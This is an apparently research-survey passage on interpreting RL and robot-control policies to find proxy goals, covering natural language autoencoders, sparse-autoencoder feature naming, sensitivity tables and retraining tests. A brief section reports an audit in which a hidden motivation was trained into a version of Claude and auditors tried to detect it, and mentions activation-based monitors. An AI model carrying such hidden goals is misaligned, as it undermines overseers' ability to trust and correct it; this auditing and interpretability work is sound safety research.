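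To choose a parameter, the inspector first needs the input-side description, because they have to know what in the image changes the feature's activation. An output-side description such as "makes the agent go right" doesn't correspond to anything in CoinRun's code.

The inspector needs the output side, meaning the feature's effect on the agent's actions, to estimate the reward gap. It can also show that the inspector is studying the wrong feature. An inspector who knew that the actor's strongest features favored going right, almost regardless of what was in view, would soon ask in which levels going right fails.

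### Models that put activations into words

Since May 2026, there has been a way to skip the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model, the verbalizer, to turn an activation vector $h$ into a short text. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to recover the vector. The closer its answer $\hat h$ comes to $h$, the more reward the verbalizer gets. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

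$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can produce useful leads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an auditor had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools.

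Another case resembles the inspection of a pilot agent. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the NLA's descriptions of the model's internal state suggested it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Such descriptions can therefore help people find a fixable problem in the training setup, although here the researchers still had to search the data to find it.

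#### How much of the text is invented

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split NLA texts into claims and used a language model to check each one against the passage given to the target model. They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Depending on the NLA, the passage contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. One passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA text for it gave three wrong names, including Kristopher Ellis.

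The NLA's text was still informative enough for a language model that read nothing else to pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, the texts contained more invented claims and writing defects as reconstruction improved.

These percentages aren't exactly error rates, because a model may represent things that aren't in the passage, such as a guess about what comes next, and a text that mentions them could be accurate. But this doesn't easily explain three different surnames for one singer.

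Accuracy also depends on the kind of claim. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic found that 64% of its Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about a detail. Anthropic therefore reads the texts for themes and tries to confirm findings by other means. Reading for themes is sensible for auditing but less helpful for choosing a parameter. The theme of a CoinRun frame might be "reaching the coin at the end of the level", which is common to every explanation of the agent's behavior. The inspector needs to know whether the coin, the wall or the position matters, and the texts are least reliable about such details.

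The same post describes an experiment that investigates the cause. An NLA normally begins its training with descriptions written by Claude. The experimenters had Claude write false ones instead, then trained the NLA as usual. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The experiment used one small model and relatively little data, and the false descriptions usually still quoted the passage's last word correctly, which may carry much of the information. Even so, the result shows that the training objective does little to rule out false descriptions.

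Šekrst and Geld explain that a text can identify an activation well enough for good reconstruction without describing it correctly. If a verbalizer wrote "a lighthouse" for every frame with a coin in a corner, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for and recover the activation perfectly.

An experiment on rhyming partly answers this objection. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the NLA's text, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so at least some of the words in the text correspond to something the model uses. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits establish a causal connection, but argue that they don't establish what kind of state the text describes.

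Rewarding accuracy directly helps somewhat. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final phase of training, which made the texts considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague. All their test scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some then declined even though reconstruction kept improving.

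#### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence for choosing parameters. They built a system that finds odd behavior in language models, edits the prompt, and measures whether the behavior changes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the function's parameters to a and b, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. Editing a prompt this way is much like changing one factor in an environment.

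The researchers then gave another language model a transcript and a proposed edit and asked it whether the edit would change the behavior. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder with written feature descriptions, or a model that answers questions about activations. None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone, for either of the two models studied or with any of three families of predictor.

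The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior in question, but did not connect the two. For edits that changed the behavior, the NLA's texts explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The tools sometimes helped the predictors and sometimes misled them, and these effects roughly canceled out.

These tools had done well in earlier tests on models with planted quirks, but the researchers note that such quirks may not be typical. The researchers also let the predictor read activations but not change them, since a tool that could change them might just have run the experiment. An inspector with a simulator is free to run it.

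In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms to safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic's production monitors build on it, but the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

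### When the outputs are movements

Most of these methods require the network under study to read or write text. An NLA starts from copies of the target model, so that model has to be able to write. The CoinRun agent can't write, so someone would have to train a separate language model to interpret its activations.

Robot controllers that take written instructions are an intermediate case. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, explain why their features are hard to describe. In a language model, researchers can name a feature by the words it makes more likely or by the texts that activate it. OpenVLA, one of the controllers in the paper, outputs each action as seven numbers with 256 possible values each, so a feature's effect might be to make one of the numbers slightly larger. Anything with an everyday name, such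 as picking up a cup, takes many correct actions in a row. Checking a description also requires running the whole task on the robot or in its simulator.

Their solution starts from events in the robot's movement. A program finds when the arm's path changes and groups similar moments by the camera images, the arm's state and the progress through the task. It then ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at those moments. A vision-language model can add a short phrase to each group, but the ranking doesn't use the phrases. In OpenVLA, suppressing single features chosen this way measurably reduced the success rate. In the other controller, changing single features in the part that processes images and language had little effect, while the part that produces movements broke down under nearly every ranking the team tried.

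Here too, a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct activations well without preserving behavior. At one layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance, yet replacing the activations with its reconstructions cut the success rate from 68% to zero. Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to small errors that change the selected movement and build up from step to step. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise finds that in language models, reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce behavior more accurately.

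Naming features after events makes it harder to choose parameters, because "approach", "contact" and "release" are things the robot does, and no simulator setting corresponds to them. A feature that activates at the moment of grasping could depend on the object's color, its place on the table or the angle of the gripper, and the event's name doesn't narrow this down. The method also misses changes that don't affect the arm's path, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

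### From a fluent description to a named parameter

On the mouse's training levels, a description such as "approaching cheese in the upper right corner" could score well however many random frames it was tested on. The inspector still couldn't tell from it whether the feature depends on the cheese or on the corner.

To guide the choice, a description would have to specify a setting in the code, at least two values for it, and what should happen to the feature and the mouse under each. For example, a description could state that when the mouse is next to the cheese, the feature will be strong if the cheese is in the upper right corner and weak if it is in the middle, and that a mouse starting elsewhere will run past cheese in the middle to reach the corner. The first part is a prediction about the difference $\Delta_i$ in the feature's strength at the goal, and the second is a prediction of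 a reward gap. Both can turn out to be false, and an inspector could ask a language model to write its descriptions in this form.

An NLA's text is further from this, because it describes an activation at one moment, whereas a parameter describes how levels differ. An inspector who had an NLA for the pilot could compare its texts for two frames that differ only in where the cheese is. A change from "corner" to "middle of the maze" would be a lead. But at the error rates measured so far, many of the details would probably change anyway, so the inspector would need many such pairs before drawing any conclusion from the difference.

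## Naming features with the simulator's own variables

A simulator keeps an exact record of things that people and language models have to guess from images, such as where a bowl is and whether the gripper is touching it. An inspector can therefore start from these quantities and look for features that vary with them. A label chosen this way has a definition in the environment's code, but it can still be wrong, and the quantity it names isn't always one that someone can set.

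### How MIND chooses a name

The most detailed version of this approach is MIND, which Ahmed and colleagues developed to explain why robots fail. They tested it mainly on two controllers, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. $\pi_{0.5}$ uses one network to process images and language and another, called the action expert, to generate movements. Most of the tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a black bowl on a plate.

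Before examining any activations, the researchers fix a list of concepts. State concepts describe the situation, for example "bowl grasped" or "gripper near bowl". Decision concepts describe the coming action, for example "gripper closing next". The simulator marks each concept as true or false on every recorded frame. A sparse autoencoder, trained without those marks, supplies the features. The naming then goes as follows:

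1. Decide when a feature counts as firing. The method tries several thresholds, from 0 to 30% of the feature's highest recorded strength.
2. Compare the firings with each concept. If $F$ is the set of cases in which the feature fires and $X_c$ the set in which concept $c$ is true, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap X_c|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap X_c|}{|X_c|}$$

3. Discard every concept with a precision below 0.9 or a recall below 0.05, and every feature with fewer than 50 firings.
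4. Among the concepts that remain, choose the one with the highest recall. If none remains, the feature stays unnamed.
5. Test the name on episodes that played no part in choosing it. It has to clear the same thresholds, with firings in at least five episodes and no more than half of them in any one.
6. For decision concepts, steer the feature and see whether the robot moves as the name predicts.

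Suppose a feature fires on 200 frames. The gripper is closed on 194 of them and holds the bowl on 186, so "gripper closed" and "bowl grasped" both have a precision above 0.9. The whole recording has 2,600 frames where the gripper is closed and 2,000 where it holds the bowl, so the recalls are 7.5% and 9.3%. The rule picks "bowl grasped", although "gripper closed" has the higher precision.

The feature is silent on more than 90% of the frames in which the robot holds the bowl, so this name is much too broad. The strict precision threshold protects against names that are too narrow, but the low recall threshold lets very broad ones through. (Huang and colleagues, in their audit of GPT-4's descriptions, used the two terms the other way round, because they started from the description rather than the feature.)

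Combining several narrow features to cover a concept can lower precision. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* uses a similar measure on a small agent that sorts shapes into buckets. Together, features that were each at least 80% precise covered every decision involving a given bucket. But treating the firing of any one of them as a sign of that bucket gave an average precision of only 51%.

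Ahmed and colleagues named OpenVLA's features using nine tasks with twelve starting states each, then tested the names at eight other starting states and on a tenth task. At the new starting states, 15 to 31 features kept a decision name and 13 to 28 kept a state name, depending on the group of tasks. Using the same rule, they found no names for individual neurons, random directions or the features of an untrained copy of the network.

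The test on new episodes catches names that fit only a few recordings, but it misses a correlate that is still present in the new episodes. If the bowl always starts in the same spot, "gripper near bowl" and "gripper near that spot" are true on nearly the same frames while the arm is reaching, so both names can pass. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) make the same point about robot controllers in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, arguing that an object and its location in training vary together in every learned feature, so steering one feature can't show which of the two the policy follows.

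### What steering confirmed

To steer OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the robot ran. For twelve of the fourteen motion concepts, the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction rose from between 0 and 0.25 to at least 0.92. Holding other features or random directions at the same strength raised the share by at most 0.08. The effect was weaker for the other two concepts, both downward movements, where the share rose from about a third to 0.68 and 0.54.

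On $\pi_{0.5}$, steering moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Steering a feature named for movement in the $+x$ direction reduced the share of $+x$ steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while steering random features gave a share of 0.48. Probes trained on the correct answers had the same problem, so the naming rule isn't the cause. In this network, the directions that best predict a movement point away from the direction that causes it. Steering a feature labeled $-x$, whose precision was too low for it to be named, raised the share of $+x$ steps to 1.00, and the robot stopped completing the task.

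An inspector who relied on the name alone would therefore know which movement a $\pi_{0.5}$ feature concerns but might get its effect backwards. The steering also tested only decision names. State names matter more for choosing an environment factor, and the only evidence for them is how well the features' firings match the simulator's record.

### What a fixed list leaves out

MIND also uses the named features to diagnose failures. When their activity differs from their activity in successful attempts, MIND raises an alarm, and a language model writes a short note based on which concepts were active. The prompt doesn't allow the model to mention any concept outside the list.

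The alarms work well in simulation, but the notes identified the right category of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A mechanical rule applied to the same record identified 16, so the language model wasn't the limiting factor. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the concepts, which don't cover the phases of the task that distinguish one type of failure from another.

The same limit affects anyone looking for an environment factor. To make $\pi_{0.5}$ fail more often, the researchers moved every movable object by up to about 13 cm and rotated it by up to 45 degrees, and 120 of the first 400 attempts failed. Their concepts describe the gripper, contact with objects, the phase of the task, the object in each part of the image, and the upcoming action, but not how far an object is from its usual place. A note could include the fact that the policy closed the gripper too early,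 but not that the cause was someone moving the bowl.

A longer list would help, and a simulator can easily report displacement. But someone has to think of adding it, just as someone has to think of a concept before training a probe for it. A concept can also lack a named feature even though the network represents it. On a physical robot that puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, a probe could read every listed concept from the network. But only 14 concepts had a named feature at the last word of the instruction, where the researchers looked for features of the robot's state and next action.

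### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues don't need a concept list, because they rank features by how the features' activity changes at events in the robot's movement. A feature scores well if its activity consistently spikes briefly, steps up or steps down at the same kind of event.

A feature's timing was a better guide to its effect on success than how active it was around the events. With OpenVLA, the robot normally succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. Ablating the five best-timed features one at a time reduced this to 48.8% on average. Ablating the most active features reduced it to 63.8%, and ablating random features made almost no difference. The best-timed and most active features were nearly all different.

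But features chosen for an event in one task mattered about as much in other tasks, which suggests that many of them serve manipulation in general. The ranking can also miss features that affect how the robot performs a task. In $\pi_{0.5}$, amplifying one randomly chosen feature made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and all 30 attempts still succeeded.

The method needs only the camera images and the recorded state of the arm and gripper, so it also works without a simulator to check whether the robot has grasped the bowl. The inspector still has to work out what the feature tracks at each event.

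### Memorized and general features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, started from the features' patterns of activity instead. At each time step they averaged the activations of all the tokens, mostly patches of the camera images, into one vector and fitted the autoencoder to these averages. They compared the features' activity with the video and labeled 30 features by hand. Fifteen were general, active in short bursts at similar events in many episodes, and the other fifteen were memorized, active for long stretches of a few similar episodes.

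A classifier trained on these 30 examples sorted the rest. For LIBERO it was

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

where $o$ is how many times the feature comes on per episode, $c$ the share of episodes in which it is ever active, $a$ its average strength, and $r$ the relative length of its active stretches. The classifier labeled 97.4% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s features as memorized after training on LIBERO, and 99.6% of OpenVLA's. For a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on DROID, a larger and more varied collection of real robot recordings, a second classifier gave 89.2%.

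Memorized features can still be meaningful. In a random sample of 120 features, people could interpret 95. The general features could also be steered convincingly. Amplifying a feature for lining up with an object made the robot hover over the object without picking it up, and amplifying one for carrying made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

#### The policy or the method

If the policies really memorize this much, most of a pilot's features will reflect particular scenes, leaving few to match to parameters. If the apparent memorization is a product of the method, a better method might find many more features that can be matched.

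Ahmed and colleagues blame the method, objecting that it averages the tokens and that a person chose names from a feature's strongest episodes without testing them on others. Swann and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem with the classifier. One feature came on at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or task, apparently because the arm was in its home position. The formula gives it a probability of only 0.27. Even if it came on once in every episode, the probability would be about 0.37, and the classifier would still call it memorized. The same problem would affect a CoinRun feature that came on only when the agent reached the coin, because that happens at most once per level.

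There is also evidence that averaging can destroy information. In tests by Grant and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ running on an autoencoder's reconstructions succeeded in 81% of attempts when they treated each token separately and 3% when they averaged the tokens. However, those tokens were for upcoming actions rather than image patches, and another controller, SmolVLA, did equally well either way. In a small trial without full averaging, Swann and colleagues still found signs of generality in fewer than ten features per layer, but they also merged all the patches of each camera image in that trial.

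The evidence that the policies are at fault comes partly from comparing LIBERO with DROID, where the same procedure found more general features after more varied training. Some of that difference could come from using two classifiers. Grant and colleagues also recorded $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations during one task and wrote them into the last two layers of the action expert during another. The robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time, which they interpret as evidence of a movement program tied to fixed coordinates.

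This is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks, because layers so close to the output largely determine the action. Replaying their activations could reproduce the old movement even in a policy that had learned to look for the object. When researchers left the activations unchanged in the same kind of policy on a physical arm, it went to an object they had moved by 10 to 15 cm.

The two groups' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest, at least for OpenVLA. At most 59 of the 16,384 features (0.4%) in one of Ahmed and colleagues' dictionaries kept a name at new starting states, and Swann and colleagues classed 0.4% of OpenVLA's features as general. The results do differ for $\pi_{0.5}$. Ahmed and colleagues' failure monitor used 4,425 named features out of 36,864 (12%), while Swann and colleagues classed 2.6% as general. The 12% includes names that might fail on new episodes,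 and an unnamed feature may follow something that isn't on the list.

So the method probably explains much of the result for $\pi_{0.5}$, while OpenVLA has few features of general use by either count. A direct test would apply both procedures to the same recordings, with and without averaging. Ahmed and colleagues' ablations don't include that comparison. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) reuses the four activity measures and adds three that separate features that respond to the current scene from those that predict a later one, but its categories don't identify an environment variable either.

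### A sensitivity table

You can't measure a parameter's effect from a recording in which it never changed. In the mouse's original levels, "cheese in the upper right corner" is true on every frame, so every feature matches it with a precision of 1. Ahmed and colleagues did change the environment of $\pi_{0.5}$, but they moved and rotated all the objects together, so their results don't show which change affected which feature.

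The inspector can instead vary one parameter at a time and collect the results in a sensitivity table, with a row for each feature and a column for each change. For each column, the simulator renders $N$ pairs of frames that differ only in the parameter. If $a$ is its usual value and $b$ the new one, the entry for feature $j$ and parameter $i$ is

$$S_{ji} = \frac{1}{N s_j}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_j(o_n^{\,b}) - f_j(o_n^{\,a})\right]$$

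where $s_j$ is how much the feature normally varies between frames (its standard deviation). An entry of −2 means that the change lowers the feature by twice its normal variation.

The table below uses invented numbers for a pilot that has learned to put a bowl on a plate, with the bowl always starting in the same spot. It has two columns for moving the bowl because the result depends on where the arm is. In one, the arm stays over the usual spot, which is now empty, and in the other it moves with the bowl.

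| Feature, with its name from a concept list | Move bowl, arm over usual spot | Move bowl, arm over bowl | Move plate | Recolor bowl | Dim lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. "Gripper near bowl" | −2.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2. "Gripper near bowl" | 0.1 | −2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 3. "Approaching bowl" | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4. "Bowl in view" | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
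| 5. "Bowl grasped" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Features 1 and 2 have the same name, and both clearly match the bowl's position, but they follow different things. Feature 1 switches off when the bowl is gone. Feature 2 stays on over the empty spot and switches off when the arm is over the bowl somewhere else, so it follows the location rather than the bowl. It corresponds to the corner in the mouse example, and moving the bowl is the right way to test it. An inspector with only the first column would have seen a blank and stopped considering the bowl's position.

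Feature 3 falls when either the bowl or the plate moves, so it may follow the distance between them. Moving both by the same amount in the same direction would test this, because a feature that follows distance should not change. Feature 4 responds to both color and lighting, probably because each changes how dark the bowl looks. Neither change reduces the reward for going to the usual spot, so randomizing color and lighting would not correct that proxy.

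Feature 5 is blank because the bowl is on the table in all these frames. The inspector would have to add frames in which the robot is holding the bowl. Blanks can have other causes, including proxies that no available parameter affects. Changing one parameter at a time also misses some combinations. For example, a feature that stays on as long as either the bowl or the plate is in its usual place would be blank in both of their columns.

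The table takes little computing, because five columns of 50 pairs need at most 500 images, and passing each image through the network once gives the strength of every feature. A bigger concern is that some entries will be large by chance. With 16,384 features, the table has 81,920 entries, and even if no parameter affected any feature, about 3,700 of them would lie more than two standard errors from zero. The inspector should therefore measure the largest entries again with new seeds before acting on them.

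### Recorded variables that nobody can set

"Bowl grasped" has an exact definition in the simulator, but it isn't a parameter, because the simulator computes it at each step from the contact between gripper and bowl, which depends on what the policy has just done. Many of the variables that are useful for naming features are of this kind.

| Recorded variable | What determines it | Nearest thing someone can set |
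| --- | --- | --- |
| Object in a given part of the image | The layout, the camera and the arm's movements | Object and camera positions |
| Gripper near bowl | The layout and the arm's movements | Starting positions of the arm and bowl |
| Bowl grasped | The policy's actions and the physics of contact | The bowl's weight, size or friction |
| Gripper closing next | The policy | Nothing directly |

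An inspector could obtain frames for feature 5 by loading a saved simulator state in which the robot is already holding the bowl. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, restored saved states and let OpenVLA continue from them several times to estimate when a failing attempt could no longer be rescued. But a saved state also brings its own arm posture, bowl position and progress through the task, so comparing it with an ordinary starting state would be a fat-hand intervention. The policy also regains control after the first step over whether the bowl stays in the gripper.

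A better use of the name is to ask what else the feature might be following. In successful attempts, a closed gripper nearly always holds the bowl, so a feature named "bowl grasped" may instead follow the closed gripper. Ahmed and colleagues saw something like this on the stove task, where features named for holding the lid came on briefly in attempts in which the robot never grasped it. In a simulator, the inspector could lower the bowl's friction so that it sometimes slips out of the gripper but stays within reach for another try. If the feature stays on after the slip and the robot moves its empty gripper to the plate, friction is a useful parameter to vary, even though it isn't part of the feature's name.

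## Testing a named factor by changing the environment and retraining

A large entry in a sensitivity table shows that a parameter changes a feature. This is the weakest of three kinds of evidence that an inspector has found the right parameter. The other two take more work because an agent has to play the changed levels or train on them.

- **Response test.** Change the parameter in matched frames, and check that the feature's strength changes as its label predicts.
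- **Behavior test.** Let the pilot play levels with the parameter changed, and check that it does what an agent pursuing the proxy would do.
- **Retraining test.** Train a fresh agent with the parameter randomized, and check on distinguishing levels whether it still follows the proxy.

| Test | What passing it shows | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response | The feature depends on the parameter | The agent may not use the feature |
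| Behavior | The agent's actions depend on the parameter in the predicted way | The effect may run through other features, or the unfamiliar level may have confused the agent |
| Retraining | Training with this parameter randomized yields an agent that doesn't follow the proxy in the levels tested | The label may be wrong, and the new agent may follow another proxy |

The retraining test needs two comparison agents, one trained for just as long on the original levels and one trained with some other parameter randomized just as widely. Without them, the designer can't tell whether an improvement came from varying the chosen parameter, from longer training, or from variety in general. If retraining brings no improvement, that doesn't rule out the parameter, because the designer may have varied it too little or in too few levels.

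### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the mouse agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. In training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares of the maze. In a layer about halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels whose activity followed the cheese wherever they put it. These channels pass the response test for the cheese's position, but the mouse still ignores the cheese in many mazes. An inspector who relied on that test alone would be wrongly reassured, just like one who relied on the label "Coin".

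Even if a parameter also passes the behavior test, it can change the feature and the behavior by separate routes. Mini and colleagues checked the link between feature and behavior by replacing the eleven channels' activations with activations recorded in another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect the choice mostly through the cheese's location, though they also carry some other information.

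Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze. The researchers measured this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to the chosen square. Averaged over all the squares of small mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese.

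Mini and colleagues took the difference between activations in a maze with and without an open path to the extreme top right corner, and used it as a steering direction. Adding this direction made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. Someone who had tried only subtraction might have wrongly concluded that the direction doesn't affect behavior.

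The result of the behavior test can depend on where the cheese is placed. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes that had a fork and cheese outside the region used in training. It reached the cheese less often when the cheese was far from the corner or the fork. Three such distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. Straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the mouse turns toward cheese that looks close. A test that moved the cheese only a few squares would mostly show a mouse that seeks cheese.

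Even a network trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 15-by-15 squares of a 25-by-25 grid succeeded less often when the cheese was farther from the corner. A retraining test should therefore include values of the factor well outside the training range.

### Pong without a visible opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a proxy in Pong by training agents on named objects and relations instead of raw images, then converting each policy into a decision tree. Moves in the Pong tree depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This strategy works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent had a correlation of 0.996.

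For the behavior test, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep networks trained on images. The deep networks' importance maps had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles.

The drop has two other possible explanations. The game might be unwinnable for a player who can't see the opponent, or the missing paddle might have confused the networks. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects the agent receives and trained again. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible, which counts against the first explanation. To test the second, a tester can use another of their modified games, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. This breaks the correlation while leaving the image almost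 normal.

The environment change that corresponds to removing the opponent from the network's input would be to vary the opponent's movement during training, for example by having it stand still part of the time. The ball's position would then be the only reliable guide. Removing an input isn't randomization, and a network that receives the whole image has no separate object inputs to remove.

The modified games come from *HackAtari* (2024), which offered 50 variations of 16 Atari games. By the time of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The variations change values in the game's memory, like Atrey and colleagues' state edits, so training on them takes hardly longer than training on the originals. Most of them make the game simpler, so a person should do at least as well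 as before. Simplifying the task is a good rule for behavior tests in general, because an agent that gets worse at an easier game has probably been relying on something it shouldn't.

### "Color" as a label that was too coarse

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. It then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it seems to have learned "color". To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes for their paper *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

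Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent may have preferred the gem partly because it was visible more often. They therefore used small mazes without dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colors. These changes also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes.

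The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as before. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. Most agents could still find their way, so the difference was in their goals.

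The explanation is that images store yellow as high values in the red and green channels and none in the blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favors either. In the ordinary mazes, the background textures are stronger in some channels than in others, which probably explains why red and green lines gave different results. The difference largely disappeared with plain black backgrounds. So the backgrounds may have influenced which proxy the agents learned, even though they had nothing to do with the reward.

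On black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between a red line and a yellow gem, so the color channel explains much of the behavior but not all of it. In another batch, the training line was pure red and visible in only one channel, so the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But those agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

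A designer who trusted the label "color" could easily randomize too little. Suppose the agent should seek lines, and the designer makes some of the yellow lines green. An agent that uses the green channel still finds every line, so its reward gap is zero. An agent that uses the red channel can't see the green lines against black. If the designer also made some lines red, both agents would miss some lines. But an agent could still succeed by heading for anything bright, because the line is the only object in the maze. For shape to matter, the levels also need a second object, such as a gem that ends the episode without a reward.

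The seed matters for the pilot as well as for the final agent, so a retraining test with one or two agents shows at best what usually happens. If half of all runs settled on each channel, five pilots would all agree only about 6% of the time, so five would usually be enough to reveal both outcomes. Rare outcomes take many more runs to find. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. At that rate, a researcher would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such agent.

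### Reading a policy, randomizing and reading it again

The clearest published case of all three stages (reading a policy, changing the environment and retraining) involves an agent whose actor is a decision tree. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly by reinforcement learning. Other methods often train a network and then approximate it with a tree, which can lose so much information that the tree no longer describes the original agent. SYMPOL still uses a neural network as the critic, but a reader doesn't need to interpret it to learn what the agent pursues.

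The test case was DistShift, the lava grid in which neither the goal nor the lava moved during training. SYMPOL learned a tree that, in effect, told the agent to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava.

The grid's code has no setting for "keep an empty square on the left", so the researchers had to work out what makes this rule succeed. The rule works because the wall leads to the goal and the lava is never in the way. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural-network policies got stuck too, but nobody could have predicted that by looking at them. The researchers then retrained the agent with both positions randomized. The new policy solved the randomized levels, and its tree contained rules for avoiding lava and walls, recognizing the goal and stepping onto it.

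Reading the second tree after retraining lets researchers check whether another shortcut has replaced the old rule. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position also reduced the proxy behavior, but researchers had only the new agent's behavior as evidence.

However, the evidence for this result is limited. Both the paper and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, which repeats the case, illustrate it with example levels and give no success rate. The researchers also varied the goal and the lava together, so it isn't clear whether both changes were necessary. Testing each change separately would have been quick, because SYMPOL's training runs took less than 30 seconds on average.

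### Changing one attribute of a text

For an agent that works with text, a designer may want to vary something like tone or helpfulness, which no simulator has a setting for. A language model can rewrite the text instead, but it tends to change other things too, which makes the rewrite a fat-hand intervention.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The aim is to measure how much a score depends on one attribute, such as positive sentiment. Comparing existing positive and negative texts can mislead, because the negative ones may also contain more typos. Rewriting each negative text as a positive one keeps the topic the same, but GPT-4o, the rewriter in the paper's examples, nearly always corrects typos too. The comparison then measures the combined effect of sentiment and typos.

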